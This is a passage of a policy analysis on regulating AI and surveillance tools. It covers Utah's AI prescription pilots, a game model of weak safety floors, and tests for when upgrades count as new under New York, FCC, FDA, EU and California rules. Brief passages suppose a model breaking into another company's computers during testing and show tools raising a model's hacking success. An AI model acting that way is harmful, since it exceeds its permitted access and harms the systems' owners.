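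These limits hold however capable the model becomes. Even if next year's version could recognise skin cancer, this agreement wouldn't let Nolla use it to diagnose the disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) similarly forbids any service that Doctronic's proposal doesn't specify. The Utah agreement also requires monthly reports on how often physicians agreed with the AI, and the state can end it at any time.

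Another company, Legion Health, has to meet numerical targets. *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, from the Utah Department of Commerce, reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

These targets would catch a system that is often wrong, but they are weaker against rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 renewals, there would be about a 78% chance that none occurred in the first 250, and a 29% chance that none occurred in all 1,250. Later sampling would help only if the sample included an error. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, puts Doctronic's eventual sample at about 10% of renewals.

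In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. The state has since tightened the pilot by requiring Doctronic to complete 250 checked renewals within each group of drugs before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. This matters because 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills would provide little evidence about a rarely prescribed heart drug. The state also removed two drugs from the list, and a working group from the board now reviews new proposals.

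The dispute complicates the argument that sector regulators already know their fields. Utah had medical experts on both sides, and a law that leaves the matter to the sector must still specify which of them decides. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review, which a state cannot waive.

### Uses nobody listed and uses nobody minds

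New applications keep appearing, as Schuett noted, so any list of uses will have gaps. A legislator drafting such a list in 2020 would probably have included credit scoring but not chatbots that act as therapists. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, after people had already started using them. The European Commission can add uses within the AI Act's eight areas, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

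Lawmakers can avoid gaps with a broad phrase such as "consequential decisions", but the phrase may then cover trivial uses. Texas bill HB 1709, introduced in December 2024, would have required impact assessments for AI that influenced such decisions, including employment decisions. If a supermarket chain advertised a job on a social network, the network's algorithm would choose who saw the advert, which would affect who applied and so who got the job. On a broad reading, the supermarket would have had to assess an algorithm that it didn't build and couldn't inspect. The bill failed, and in June 2025 Texas passed a narrower law that mainly prohibits developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes.

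The job advert example raises a real concern, because if the algorithm shows engineering jobs mostly to men, many women will never get the chance to apply. The EU's list does include targeted job adverts. But the social network is in a much better position than the supermarket to find and fix the problem.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects that many use-based laws require paperwork in advance from companies that could already be sued or fined for causing harm. Ball would prefer that regulators set measurable standards, which might resemble Legion's 98% target.

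### Harms without a user to regulate

Some harmful uses are already illegal but too numerous to police one at a time. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to investigate each one, while the developer might have little or no duty to make its model harder to misuse. One safeguard in the model could prevent many of those frauds.

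Other harms involve no user. For example, a model might break into another company's computers during testing, before any customer has access to it. Rules about using AI in hiring or medicine would not apply.

Wang and colleagues accept that regulators sometimes need rules about the technology itself, but only as a last resort and on three conditions. Rules about uses and consequences must be impractical for the risk, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its costs. They think loss of control over advanced AI could justify such rules, just as governments restrict access to nuclear materials before any accident. They also suggest that filters against sexual images of real people might qualify. They therefore disagree with supporters of compute thresholds partly over how many risks justify the exception.

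### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A use-based rule can also change what developers do, even though it doesn't apply to them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a mathematical game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a deployer, which adapts it for a particular use. The game has five steps:

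1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the deployer, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The deployer makes it safer, leaves it as it is or walks away.
5. If neither has walked away, the companies sell the product and share the revenue.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. If the developer brings the model to level d, the deployer raises it to level f, and they split the revenue equally, then:

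developer's profit = f/2 − d²

deployer's profit = f/2 − (f − d)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now do nothing and leave all the work to the deployer. The deployer pays 0.49², or about 0.240, and receives 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245, at no cost, which is more than the 0.188 it earned before. Final safety falls to 0.49.

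The drop can be larger. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the deployer lowers safety, in some cases by almost a quarter. The table compares four sets of rules, all with an equal split.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
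| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They couldn't reach this outcome by themselves, because once the developer had done its share, the deployer would earn more by adding only 0.25. The floors let each company rely on the other to do its part.

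Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak floor on the deployer will backfire whenever the two companies share the revenue. In an example with three deployers, a floor on the deployers alone lowered safety for two of them.

However, the result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for real AI products. One is that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, the developer would have no voluntary safety work to cut. Another is that the deployer can replace whatever the developer leaves out. A clinic can add a physician's check but may not be able to fix a model that invents medical facts. The result also assumes that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale and enforce the floor perfectly. A developer that sold the same model to thousands of unregulated customers would still have a reason to make it safe.

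The floor also has to be weak. In the same example, requiring the deployer to reach 0.6 would raise final safety to 0.6, even with no rule for the developer. The model is therefore a reason to avoid use-based rules that require less than companies already do.

The EU plans to regulate both developers and deployers, but because of a delay, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models will begin well before most of its duties for high-risk uses. That order is safer in the theoretical model, because a minimum safety standard for the developer alone raises safety, while a weak one for the deployer alone lowers it.

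## When does an upgrade count as something new?

Lawmakers have at least five ways of deciding when an upgrade counts as something new. In New York City, it depends on whether a police tool has a new function. For American radio equipment, it depends on whether the device transmits differently, and for medical devices, on whether the maker's approved plan already covered the change. The EU compares the computing used to modify an AI model with the computing used to train it, and California has each large AI company write its own test. Most of these tests can deal with a visible new feature, such as a search box on a camera system. They work less well when an AI model becomes dangerous because someone gave it better tools and more time, since the model itself hasn't changed.

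### New York's test of function

The New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025*, passed after the argument over Digidog, requires police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use "any new and distinct surveillance technology". The law treats technologies as distinct "where they differ in function" and gives four examples: cameras on drones, cameras carried by robots that move by themselves, fixed cameras, and cameras with facial recognition. All four take pictures, so "function" must include how a camera moves and what software does with its pictures.

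The police are the first to decide which of four levels an upgrade belongs to:

- For a technology with a different function, they write a new policy and take public comments for 45 days.
- For an "enhancement", or a purpose or manner of use they haven't disclosed, they publish an addendum.
- For a tool with the same function but a substantially different form, or a different maker or product name, they update the existing policy.
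- For routine patches, software updates and replacements that "do not materially alter surveillance functions or capabilities", they do nothing.

The council did not define "enhancement", so the police can still argue that a new feature needs only an addendum, but they must now make that argument where others can check it. A policy must normally name the manufacturer and product of every tool it covers. If a product appears in more than one policy, the police must publicly explain why it isn't distinct. According to the New York City Council, a companion law also lets the city's Department of Investigation request an itemised list of every surveillance technology in use.

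The new test has had some effect. *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (citymeetings.nyc, 2025) records that in February 2025 the police had 37 policies, which they had amended 16 times since 2020. The NYPD now lists 41. It moved three kinds of robot out of the policy on situational awareness cameras and into separate policies, and did the same for GPS trackers that officers fire at cars, such as StarChase, which had been covered by the policy on ordinary GPS trackers. The second change went further than the inspector general had asked, since an addendum for StarChase had been acceptable.

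The public had little part in this. The police revised 40 of the 41 policies on 4 February 2026, as the law's deadline arrived. For 36 policies, the only comment period on the department's list closed in February 2021. The four split policies have no comment period of their own, and only "Transaction Intercept" has one from after the law changed.

The descriptions of changes have also lacked detail. In the change log of the NYPD's *Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Systems* (2026), the entry for an October 2023 addendum reads, "Updated to reflect current functions of NYPD CCTV systems." A resident reading this would know that the cameras had gained or lost some function, but not which one.

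### Radios that software can change

The FCC has been judging upgrades to approved equipment for decades. It certifies a radio transmitter, such as the one in a router, partly to make sure that it won't interfere with other people's signals. The current rule is in eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations. It allows three classes of "permissive change" without a new certification:

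- A Class I change does "not degrade the characteristics reported by the manufacturer" when the FCC certified the device. The manufacturer files nothing.
- A Class II change makes the performance worse than the manufacturer reported, but still good enough to meet the FCC's minimum requirements. The manufacturer must file test results and wait for an acknowledgement before selling the changed device.
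- A Class III change is new software that alters the frequency range, the maximum power or the way the signal carries information beyond what the FCC approved. The manufacturer must file test results and wait before loading the software.

The third class is for software-defined radios, whose transmissions can change through a software update alone. Before the FCC wrote rules for them, a manufacturer that changed a transmitter's frequency or power had to apply for a new approval and wait for it, according to the Federal Register's *Software Defined Radios* (2001).

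This test works well partly because it depends on something an engineer can measure. A manufacturer decides for itself that a change is Class I, but anyone with the right equipment can check the signal. Software that doesn't affect the transmissions needs no filing, so a camera company could add person search to a device with a certified radio without telling the FCC.

The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it won't authorise on national security grounds, and from December 2025 it barred permissive changes to anything on that list. It then added foreign-made drones and, in March 2026, foreign-made consumer routers. These additions also covered devices that the FCC had already approved. The rule treated a security patch like any other change, so as written it stopped the makers of those devices from sending out even security updates.

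The FCC's engineers waived the ban for drones a month after they were listed and for routers on the day they were listed. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended both waivers until at least January 2029 for updates that reduce harm to consumers. In July the agency listed foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters, and its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) issued a similar waiver the same day. The engineers now plan to recommend making the exception for drones and routers permanent. New York avoids this problem by exempting routine patches from the start.

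### Approving changes in advance

Medical devices raise a harder question, because a software change might make a diagnosis better or worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". A 2022 law exempts changes "consistent with a predetermined change control plan". The FDA approves this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

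In *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, Vecchione reports that the FDA's guidance recommends that a plan for AI software describe the planned changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might say that it will retrain the software every year on new images, test each version on 2,000 photographs it has set aside, and release the version only if it misses no more cancers than the last one. If the company later wants the software to recognise eczema as well, the plan would not cover that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

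With a plan, the FDA evaluates the test before the manufacturer has a product waiting to ship. But the manufacturer has to foresee the change, which is realistic for a device with one job. The maker of a general-purpose model could only promise to improve it at nearly everything, which would give a regulator little to evaluate.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A "substantial modification" is a change after sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check a system must pass before sale. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they take over the provider's duties. Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the duties for the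 listed high-risk uses don't begin until December 2027.

### One third of the original training

The EU has a different test for general-purpose models, which depends on who makes the change. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's "lifecycle" begins with its main pretraining run, and anything the original developer does to it later counts as part of the same model. The developer's own retraining therefore never creates a new model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises.

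A developer in the stricter class must assess and reduce its model's risks throughout the lifecycle, and every developer that owes technical documentation must keep it up to date. Because these duties are ongoing, regulators don't need to decide whether a particular update counts as new.

Someone else who modifies the model becomes its provider only if the result is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the significant change the "core materiality test" and the compute figure a rule of thumb. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original model was in the stricter class, in which case the new provider takes on the stricter duties too.

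The Commission chose a share of the original compute because the same retraining takes more operations on a larger model. A third is still a very high threshold. The model in the earlier example trained on 15 trillion word fragments, so someone would have to retrain it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. Retraining on 100 million fragments, about as much text as 750 novels, uses a fifty-thousandth of that and could be enough to teach the model a speciality or weaken its refusals. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and describes the test as forward-looking.

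Oddly, the rule is also stricter for modifiers when the developer keeps its compute figure secret, as most do. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure must instead take a third of the legal threshold as the limit. For models in the stricter class, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the model really took 6 × 10^25, a modifier who knew this could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations, six times as many.

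The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### California's developers write their own test

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer can change that description later if it publishes the revised description and its reasons within 30 days.

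Frontier developers below the law's revenue threshold must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so their test for what counts as a substantial modification may not be written down. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to three of the law's definitions every year, and it collected public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The three definitions concern which models and developers the law covers, and don't include "substantially modified".

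There are reasons to let developers decide this. They know what they changed, and a definition written in 2025 might already be out of date. Anthropic, which endorsed the law partly for its flexibility, has proposed a federal rule under which developers would update their published safety documentation if models are "substantially modified", but it didn't define that phrase either.

A dispute over a different part of a framework suggests how this could go wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cyber risk. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It had explained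 this reading in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI may well have been sincere, but a company that writes a rule, interprets it and publishes the interpretation on release day will rarely find itself in breach. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a vaguer framework allows more reasonable interpretations. Outsiders also can't check whether a model has been "substantially modified" the way an engineer can check a radio signal.

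### A search box for old footage

Suppose New York's police could type "a man in a red jacket" and search every stored recording from their street cameras. The software would materially change what the camera system can do, so it would be more than a routine update, and the police would have to give the public at least an addendum.

It is less clear whether the police would owe a new policy for software that searches footage by description. The law treats a fixed camera and a camera with facial recognition as distinct, which suggests that picking people out of a crowd is a separate function. The law's definition of surveillance technology also includes software that processes video, so the search tool could count as a separate technology. The police could reply that officers have always looked through footage for people in red jackets and that the software only does it faster. If that argument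 held, there would be no 90-day wait and no public comment. The department's list has a separate policy for facial recognition but none for searching footage by description, so any such tool the police have must come under a broader heading such as CCTV or data analysis.

The council could have settled this by adding a fifth example to its list. Examples are an easy way to make "function" more precise, though the council would have to keep adding them.

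### A dangerous skill without retraining

The second upgrade is to an AI model. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of protected server on 2% of its attempts. Its developer then connects it to a tool that runs its code and shows whether the attack worked, and lets it keep trying for ten hours instead of ten minutes. If the model can now make 100 attempts, and each has the same independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

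1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The model has gone from almost always failing to usually succeeding without any change to its weights. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true success rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because a model with information about why an attack failed can improve the next one.

The EU's one-third test would not cover this change, because the modification used no training compute. California's 10^26 threshold would not cover it either if the model was below that threshold before the change. Neither threshold counts tools or the computing done each time the model runs, which produce the new ability. When a small model learns from a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, the Commission's method also excludes the compute that trained the large model from the small model's total.

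The table applies the wording of each test to both upgrades. In law, most of the tests cover only one of them or neither.

| Test | Search of stored footage | Model with better tools and more time |
|---|---|---|
| New York: does it "differ in function"? | At least an addendum, perhaps a new policy | Unclear, since the model does the same job more successfully |
| FCC: does it change the radio signal? | Not covered | Not covered |
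| FDA: was it in the approved plan? | Covered unless the plan listed it | Covered unless the plan listed it |
| EU, high-risk systems: was it unplanned, and does it affect compliance or purpose? | Covered if the purpose changes | Covered if it affects compliance |
| EU, general-purpose models: did it take a third of the original compute? | Not covered | Not covered |
| California: is it "substantially modified"? | Depends on the company's criteria | Depends on the company's criteria |

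The tests that work for the second upgrade measure what the system does after the change. They take more work, because someone has to run the model again with the new tools and a realistic amount of time. In the EU, a developer whose model is already in the stricter class should do this anyway as part of its continuous duty to assess risks. A developer that persuaded the Commission that its model didn't belong in that class must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. The Commission advises developers to include the tools they expect a model to use among those facts.

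### Many small steps

A test for whether an upgrade counts as new needs a baseline, and with a poor baseline, a system can change a great deal through small steps. Say a company's framework requires a new report whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10 percentage points. The model scored 40% at the last report, and the company then releases five updates that each add 4 points. If the company compares each update with the one before, the model reaches 60% without a new report. If it compares each update with the last version it reported on, it has to report at the third update, when the score is 12 points higher.

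The FCC's radio rules handle successive upgrades well. A manufacturer must compare each change with the characteristics the FCC accepted when it certified the device, however many changes came in between. It also can't make a Class III software change to a device that has already had a Class II change, so adding new transmissions to degraded hardware requires a new application.

The Commission's one-third test is weaker here because it applies to each modification separately. If four companies modified an open model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, the final version would have taken 2.2 times as much compute as the original. As the guidelines are worded, none of the four would reach the threshold for being treated as the final version's provider. The Commission could still decide that one of them had made a significant change, because the compute figure is only an indicator.

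New York's exemption for routine updates has the same gap. A vendor could let officers sort clips by colour in one update, sort them by type of clothing in the next, and then link clips of similar people from different cameras. The police might call each step immaterial, but the result would be close to the Track software, which follows people without using their faces.

### Systems already in use

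Many new laws exempt existing systems until those systems change. In the EU, most high-risk AI systems sold before the high-risk duties begin will be exempt from them unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems meant for public authorities will eventually have to comply whether or not they change.

Exempting existing systems spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improvements. For example, an employer's software might rank job applicants and mark down anyone with a career gap. The vendor could redesign the software to fix this, but the redesign might end the exemption and bring a full assessment, new records and new oversight duties, so it would be cheaper to leave the fault alone.

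General-purpose models keep their grace period when their developers upgrade them. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission says that this covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Since a developer's own retraining never counts as producing a new model, a company could release a model in July 2025, improve it heavily with reinforcement learning in 2026, and keep the later deadline. A rival that first released an equally capable model in September 2025 had duties from the start. The company would lose its advantage only by pretraining a new model, and much recent progress has come from the later stages of training.

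New York gave the police 270 days to bring all their old policies into line with the new law, including policies for tools that would have needed more disclosure if the law had existed when they arrived. Old tools got no lasting exemption, so the police had no reason to hold back an upgrade. They met the deadline, though without new comments. San Francisco also required policies for old tools but set no deadline, and 31 of those tools still lacked a policy six years later.

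### When the customer makes the change

All of these tests are harder to apply when the person making the change isn't the one who got the approval. Under FCC rules, manufacturers of software-defined radios "must take steps to ensure" that only approved software can be loaded, for example by checking an electronic signature, according to eCFR's *Software defined radios* (2005). As an exception, licensed amateur radio operators may modify certified equipment for their own stations, and they are responsible for making sure it meets the technical standards.

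A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit how customers change it. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification, such as when a customer retrains a model through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because whoever downloads the model controls the weights.

SB 53 probably doesn't cover someone who retrains another company's model with little compute, and in the EU the one-third test exempts nearly everyone who does. The Commission holds those who make the largest changes responsible on the grounds that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large changes will affect the risks. That implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes and plan for them before releasing the weights.

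Customers who only add tools are even further from falling under any of these rules, since they train nothing. A developer can test its model with the tools that customers use today, but not with a tool that someone will write next year. When that tool appears, every copy of the model already in use may gain the new ability on the same day.

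## How can capability rules and platform rules be combined?

A government can put a light duty on a whole platform, such as a yearly report, and save full review for the capabilities that warrant it. San Jose does roughly this with the technology its departments buy, and several proposals would do something similar for AI models. This takes far less work than reviewing everything, but someone has to notice each change and report it to whoever decides how closely to review it. In 2024 San Jose more than tripled its number of Flock plate readers without updating the document that sets their rules.

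### San Jose's three tiers

San Jose's privacy office reviews every new technology that a city department wants to adopt. Under the City of San José's *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (2023), it rates each proposal as low, medium or high risk on three questions:

- What data does it collect? A database of roads is low risk, a name or photograph is medium, and a criminal record is high.
- What is the data for? Deciding which neighbourhoods need youth programmes is low risk, offering a service to a particular family is medium, and law enforcement is high.
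- Do people know about it? Written consent makes a project low risk, a sign at a junction makes it medium, and little or no notice makes it high.

The office usually approves low-risk proposals after a brief check. For a medium-risk proposal, the department fills in a form and the office may ask for public comments. A high-risk proposal needs a full privacy assessment, a comment period and a three-to-five-page "data usage protocol" that lists permitted and forbidden uses. AI systems get a second rating, which considers whether people can opt out and how much harm the system could do.

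The San Francisco Controller's Office said that San Jose's high-risk uses go to the city council, but under the manual, a new high-risk protocol goes to the city manager's office and then "may rise to a relevant Council Committee". The manual also says that the office will "rarely ever reject a project outright", because it can usually negotiate changes.

### What San Jose's records show

A department doesn't need a new protocol if an existing one already covers its project. This saves a lot of paperwork, since the transport department can add a traffic camera under the policy for traffic cameras. But it also lets a platform grow a great deal under one approval. The police wrote their protocol for plate readers in August 2022. The yearly reports in the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* show what happened next:

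| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Flock plate readers at the end of the year | 149 | 474 |
| Plates read | 264 million | 361 million |
| Alerts about wanted vehicles | 167,014 | 923,159 |
| Changes to the protocol | None | None |

By the end of this period the police could also search 183 Flock networks outside the city. The report for 2023 had already announced that the number of cameras would probably pass 400. But alerts rose more than fivefold while plates read rose by 37%, so something besides the number of cameras probably changed, such as the lists of wanted vehicles. A yearly report on the whole platform reveals a jump like that, but a review of new purchases would miss it.

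The yearly checks had other benefits. The city's privacy officer examined the access logs and confirmed that every agency using the plate data was in California. The same check in Mountain View should have exposed the setting that opened its first camera's data to agencies across the country. Staff confirmed 52% of the gunshot detectors' alerts as real gunfire before a July 2023 recalibration and 82% afterwards.

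These checks are weaker at catching new capabilities. If a vendor adds a feature at no charge, someone in the department has to file a helpdesk request with "PRIVACY REVIEW" in the subject line. The police would have to report their own red-jacket search. They could argue that they didn't need to, because the protocol allows the plate readers to support "any patrol or investigative function" in a criminal case. The protocol also states that the cameras don't identify people by their physical characteristics, but that sentence describes the equipment and is not on the list of prohibited uses.

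San José's privacy staff do all this work, and the city acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps. When it graded itself against a federal framework for managing AI risks, it gave itself 1.7 out of 4 for measuring how its systems perform. It listed "system drift", a gradual change in a system's behaviour, among the things it had no thorough procedure for.

The council eventually changed the plate reader rules in March 2026, shortening the time police can keep the data and adding privacy protections (tldrgov, *City Council*, 2026). By then, local groups had sued the city over warrantless searches (Security Today, *San Jose restricts use of license plate readers amid surveillance concerns, lawsuit*). The lawsuit may have done more than the tiers to make the council reconsider the rules.

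### Features that stay off until someone agrees

A vendor could deliver every new feature switched off and wait for the customer or a regulator to turn it on, as Berkeley's police board wanted for features that affect access to data. This makes the vendor responsible for detecting changes, which makes sense because it wrote the software. The vendor also bears the cost of building the switches and supporting customers who have different features turned on, and the customer bears the cost of the time it takes to decide.

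California has part of this arrangement for its own purchases. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) requires companies bidding for state contracts to say in writing whether they will supply generative AI. The buyer then rates the risk. Under the California Department of Technology's *Procurement process for GenAI*, a buyer may consult the department about a low-risk purchase but must consult it about anything riskier. Because companies disclose generative AI when they bid, the state would also need a contract term covering AI features added later.

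Vendors can get around a consent rule by describing a new capability as an improvement to an old one. Flock, for example, could have described the extension of FreeForm from cars to people as better search. A vendor could also bundle an unwanted feature with a security fix, so that customers who refuse the feature don't get the fix. Consent rules should therefore require vendors to deliver security fixes separately and let customers install them without delay.

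It also matters who must approve a feature. A police administrator who can turn it on with one click will probably say yes more readily than a council that has to hold a hearing. But if a council must vote on 40 features a year, its members may start approving them without reading the details.

Consent works less well for abilities inside an AI model. A developer can leave out a tool, such as one that lets the model run code, until a customer asks for it, but it can't withhold a skill like Kimi's hacking this way because the skill isn't a separate component.

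### Registration with notice of change

Companies have to do less under registration, because they only have to tell the government what they have. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a national registry for the most advanced AI models. A developer would disclose how much computing and data it used, where the data came from, what tests it ran and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks, but it wouldn't have to pass any test. The government would keep the disclosures confidential and use them to learn enough to write better rules.

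Customers would do some of the enforcement. Hadfield would penalise companies that buy access to an unregistered model, much as many countries require employers to check that a new employee has permission to work. Foreign developers would have to register to sell to these customers. The government could also use registration as an "off-switch". If one developer discovered a dangerous ability that its rivals hadn't tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the affected models, and customers would have to stop using them.

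A registry entry goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or adds tools, so the design must also require developers to report changes. Britain's notification notices, for example, can require a company to tell the government before it changes a service. The developer has to detect the change and pay to file the report, and the government has to pay for people who can understand it.

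The easiest way to cheat is to register one version of a model and sell another. Hadfield points out that an outsider who tests a private model over the internet can't easily tell whether the developer has since modified it, or which model answered a particular request. A customer can check that a model's registration number is valid, but not that the model still matches its description. Penalties for false filings and inspections of the developer's records would help.

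San José keeps its own small public registry of the AI systems it uses. It adds entries as it completes reviews, so a feature that nobody submitted for review won't appear.

### Duties that grow with test results

The third design covers every large AI developer and adds duties when tests find a dangerous ability. Companies already write rules like this for themselves in safety frameworks, which list the abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework might require, for example, stronger protection against theft before the release of a model that can break into well-defended networks. The company detects the change in abilities, pays for the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also rewrite the framework, or interpret it generously, as OpenAI's critics accused it of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

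Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants the government to take over part of this job. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to test for five kinds of risk:

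- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control
- the automation of AI research itself

For each risk, the developer's framework would have to state which test results trigger a response. The frameworks would have to meet federal minimum standards, and a regulator could raise the level of safety those standards require but not lower it.

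ARI's blueprint uses compute and spending to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what those developers must do. This reduces the problem with a pure capability trigger, which gives developers a reason not to test. ARI also proposes not penalizing developers merely for truthful disclosures. A developer that kept every model just below 10^26 operations would still escape the requirements, as it would under California's law, until the regulator lowered the threshold.

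Government examiners would run their own tests and inspect the developer's safety practices, initially at public expense. If enough qualified private testers emerged, they could share the work. Because a tester that depends on a single client has a reason to be lenient, developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the law would cap how much of its income a tester could earn from one developer.

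ARI would add a notice of change for AI research, because automating it could speed up progress in every other area of risk. Developers would report every quarter how much of their research AI was doing, and would report any "material" change within four business days. A developer could still argue that a change wasn't material, but the blueprint partly addresses this by relying on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to AI systems working on their own.

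A law could also respond to a jump in ability by, for example, placing outside evaluators inside the company and making the developer wait a few months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators would be more likely to notice a jump than an official reading reports. The developer would have a reason to avoid the wait by reaching the same ability through several modest improvements, none "much stronger" than the last. To prevent that, the law would need to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

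### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city's camera platform gets 40 updates a year, and 3 of them add something that residents would want the council to consider. A full review of an update takes 60 hours of staff time, while a quick screening takes 2. Screening catches 80% of the updates that matter and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

If staff screen every update and fully review only the ones they flag, the work takes:

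- 40 × 2 = 80 hours to screen everything
- 0.8 × 3 × 60 = 144 hours to review the important updates they catch
- 0.1 × 37 × 60 = 222 hours to review false alarms

The total is 446 hours. Staff could instead review the whole platform once a year, which takes 200 hours and finds every important update, but by then the police may have been using an update for months. Under the other approaches in the table, features are assumed to stay off until staff have looked at them.

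| Approach | Hours a year | Important updates caught before use | Found at the yearly review | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every update | 2,400 | 3 | – | 0 |
| Screen first | 446 | 2.4 | – | 0.6 |
| One platform review a year | 200 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Screen first, plus the yearly review | 646 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The yearly review takes the fewest hours, but if updates arrive evenly, each important one runs for an average of six months before anyone examines it, or 18 months in total for the three. Adding screening cuts that total to 3.6 months and takes about 31 more hours for each month of unexamined use it prevents. Reviewing every update would eliminate the remaining 3.6 months, but would take about 490 hours for each. A city could reasonably add screening and decide against reviewing every update.

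The ranking depends on how often the platform changes. If it got only 9 updates a year, 3 of them still important, screening first would take 198 hours, slightly less than the yearly review. At 400 updates, screening would take more than 3,300 hours, and the city would need either a larger staff or a much quicker way to screen.

The figures also assume that staff hear about every update. If the vendor reported only half of them, screening time would halve to 223 hours, making the office look twice as efficient, but the office would miss 1.8 important updates, three times as many as with full reporting.

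Real screening may flag fewer cases than this. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* shows that the city's privacy office handled 69 requests in the last quarter of 2025 and classed two as surveillance technology, both exempt from the city's ordinance. Most of the requests were proposals for technology and projects, so they are only a rough guide to how many updates matter.

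### Do two layers double the work?

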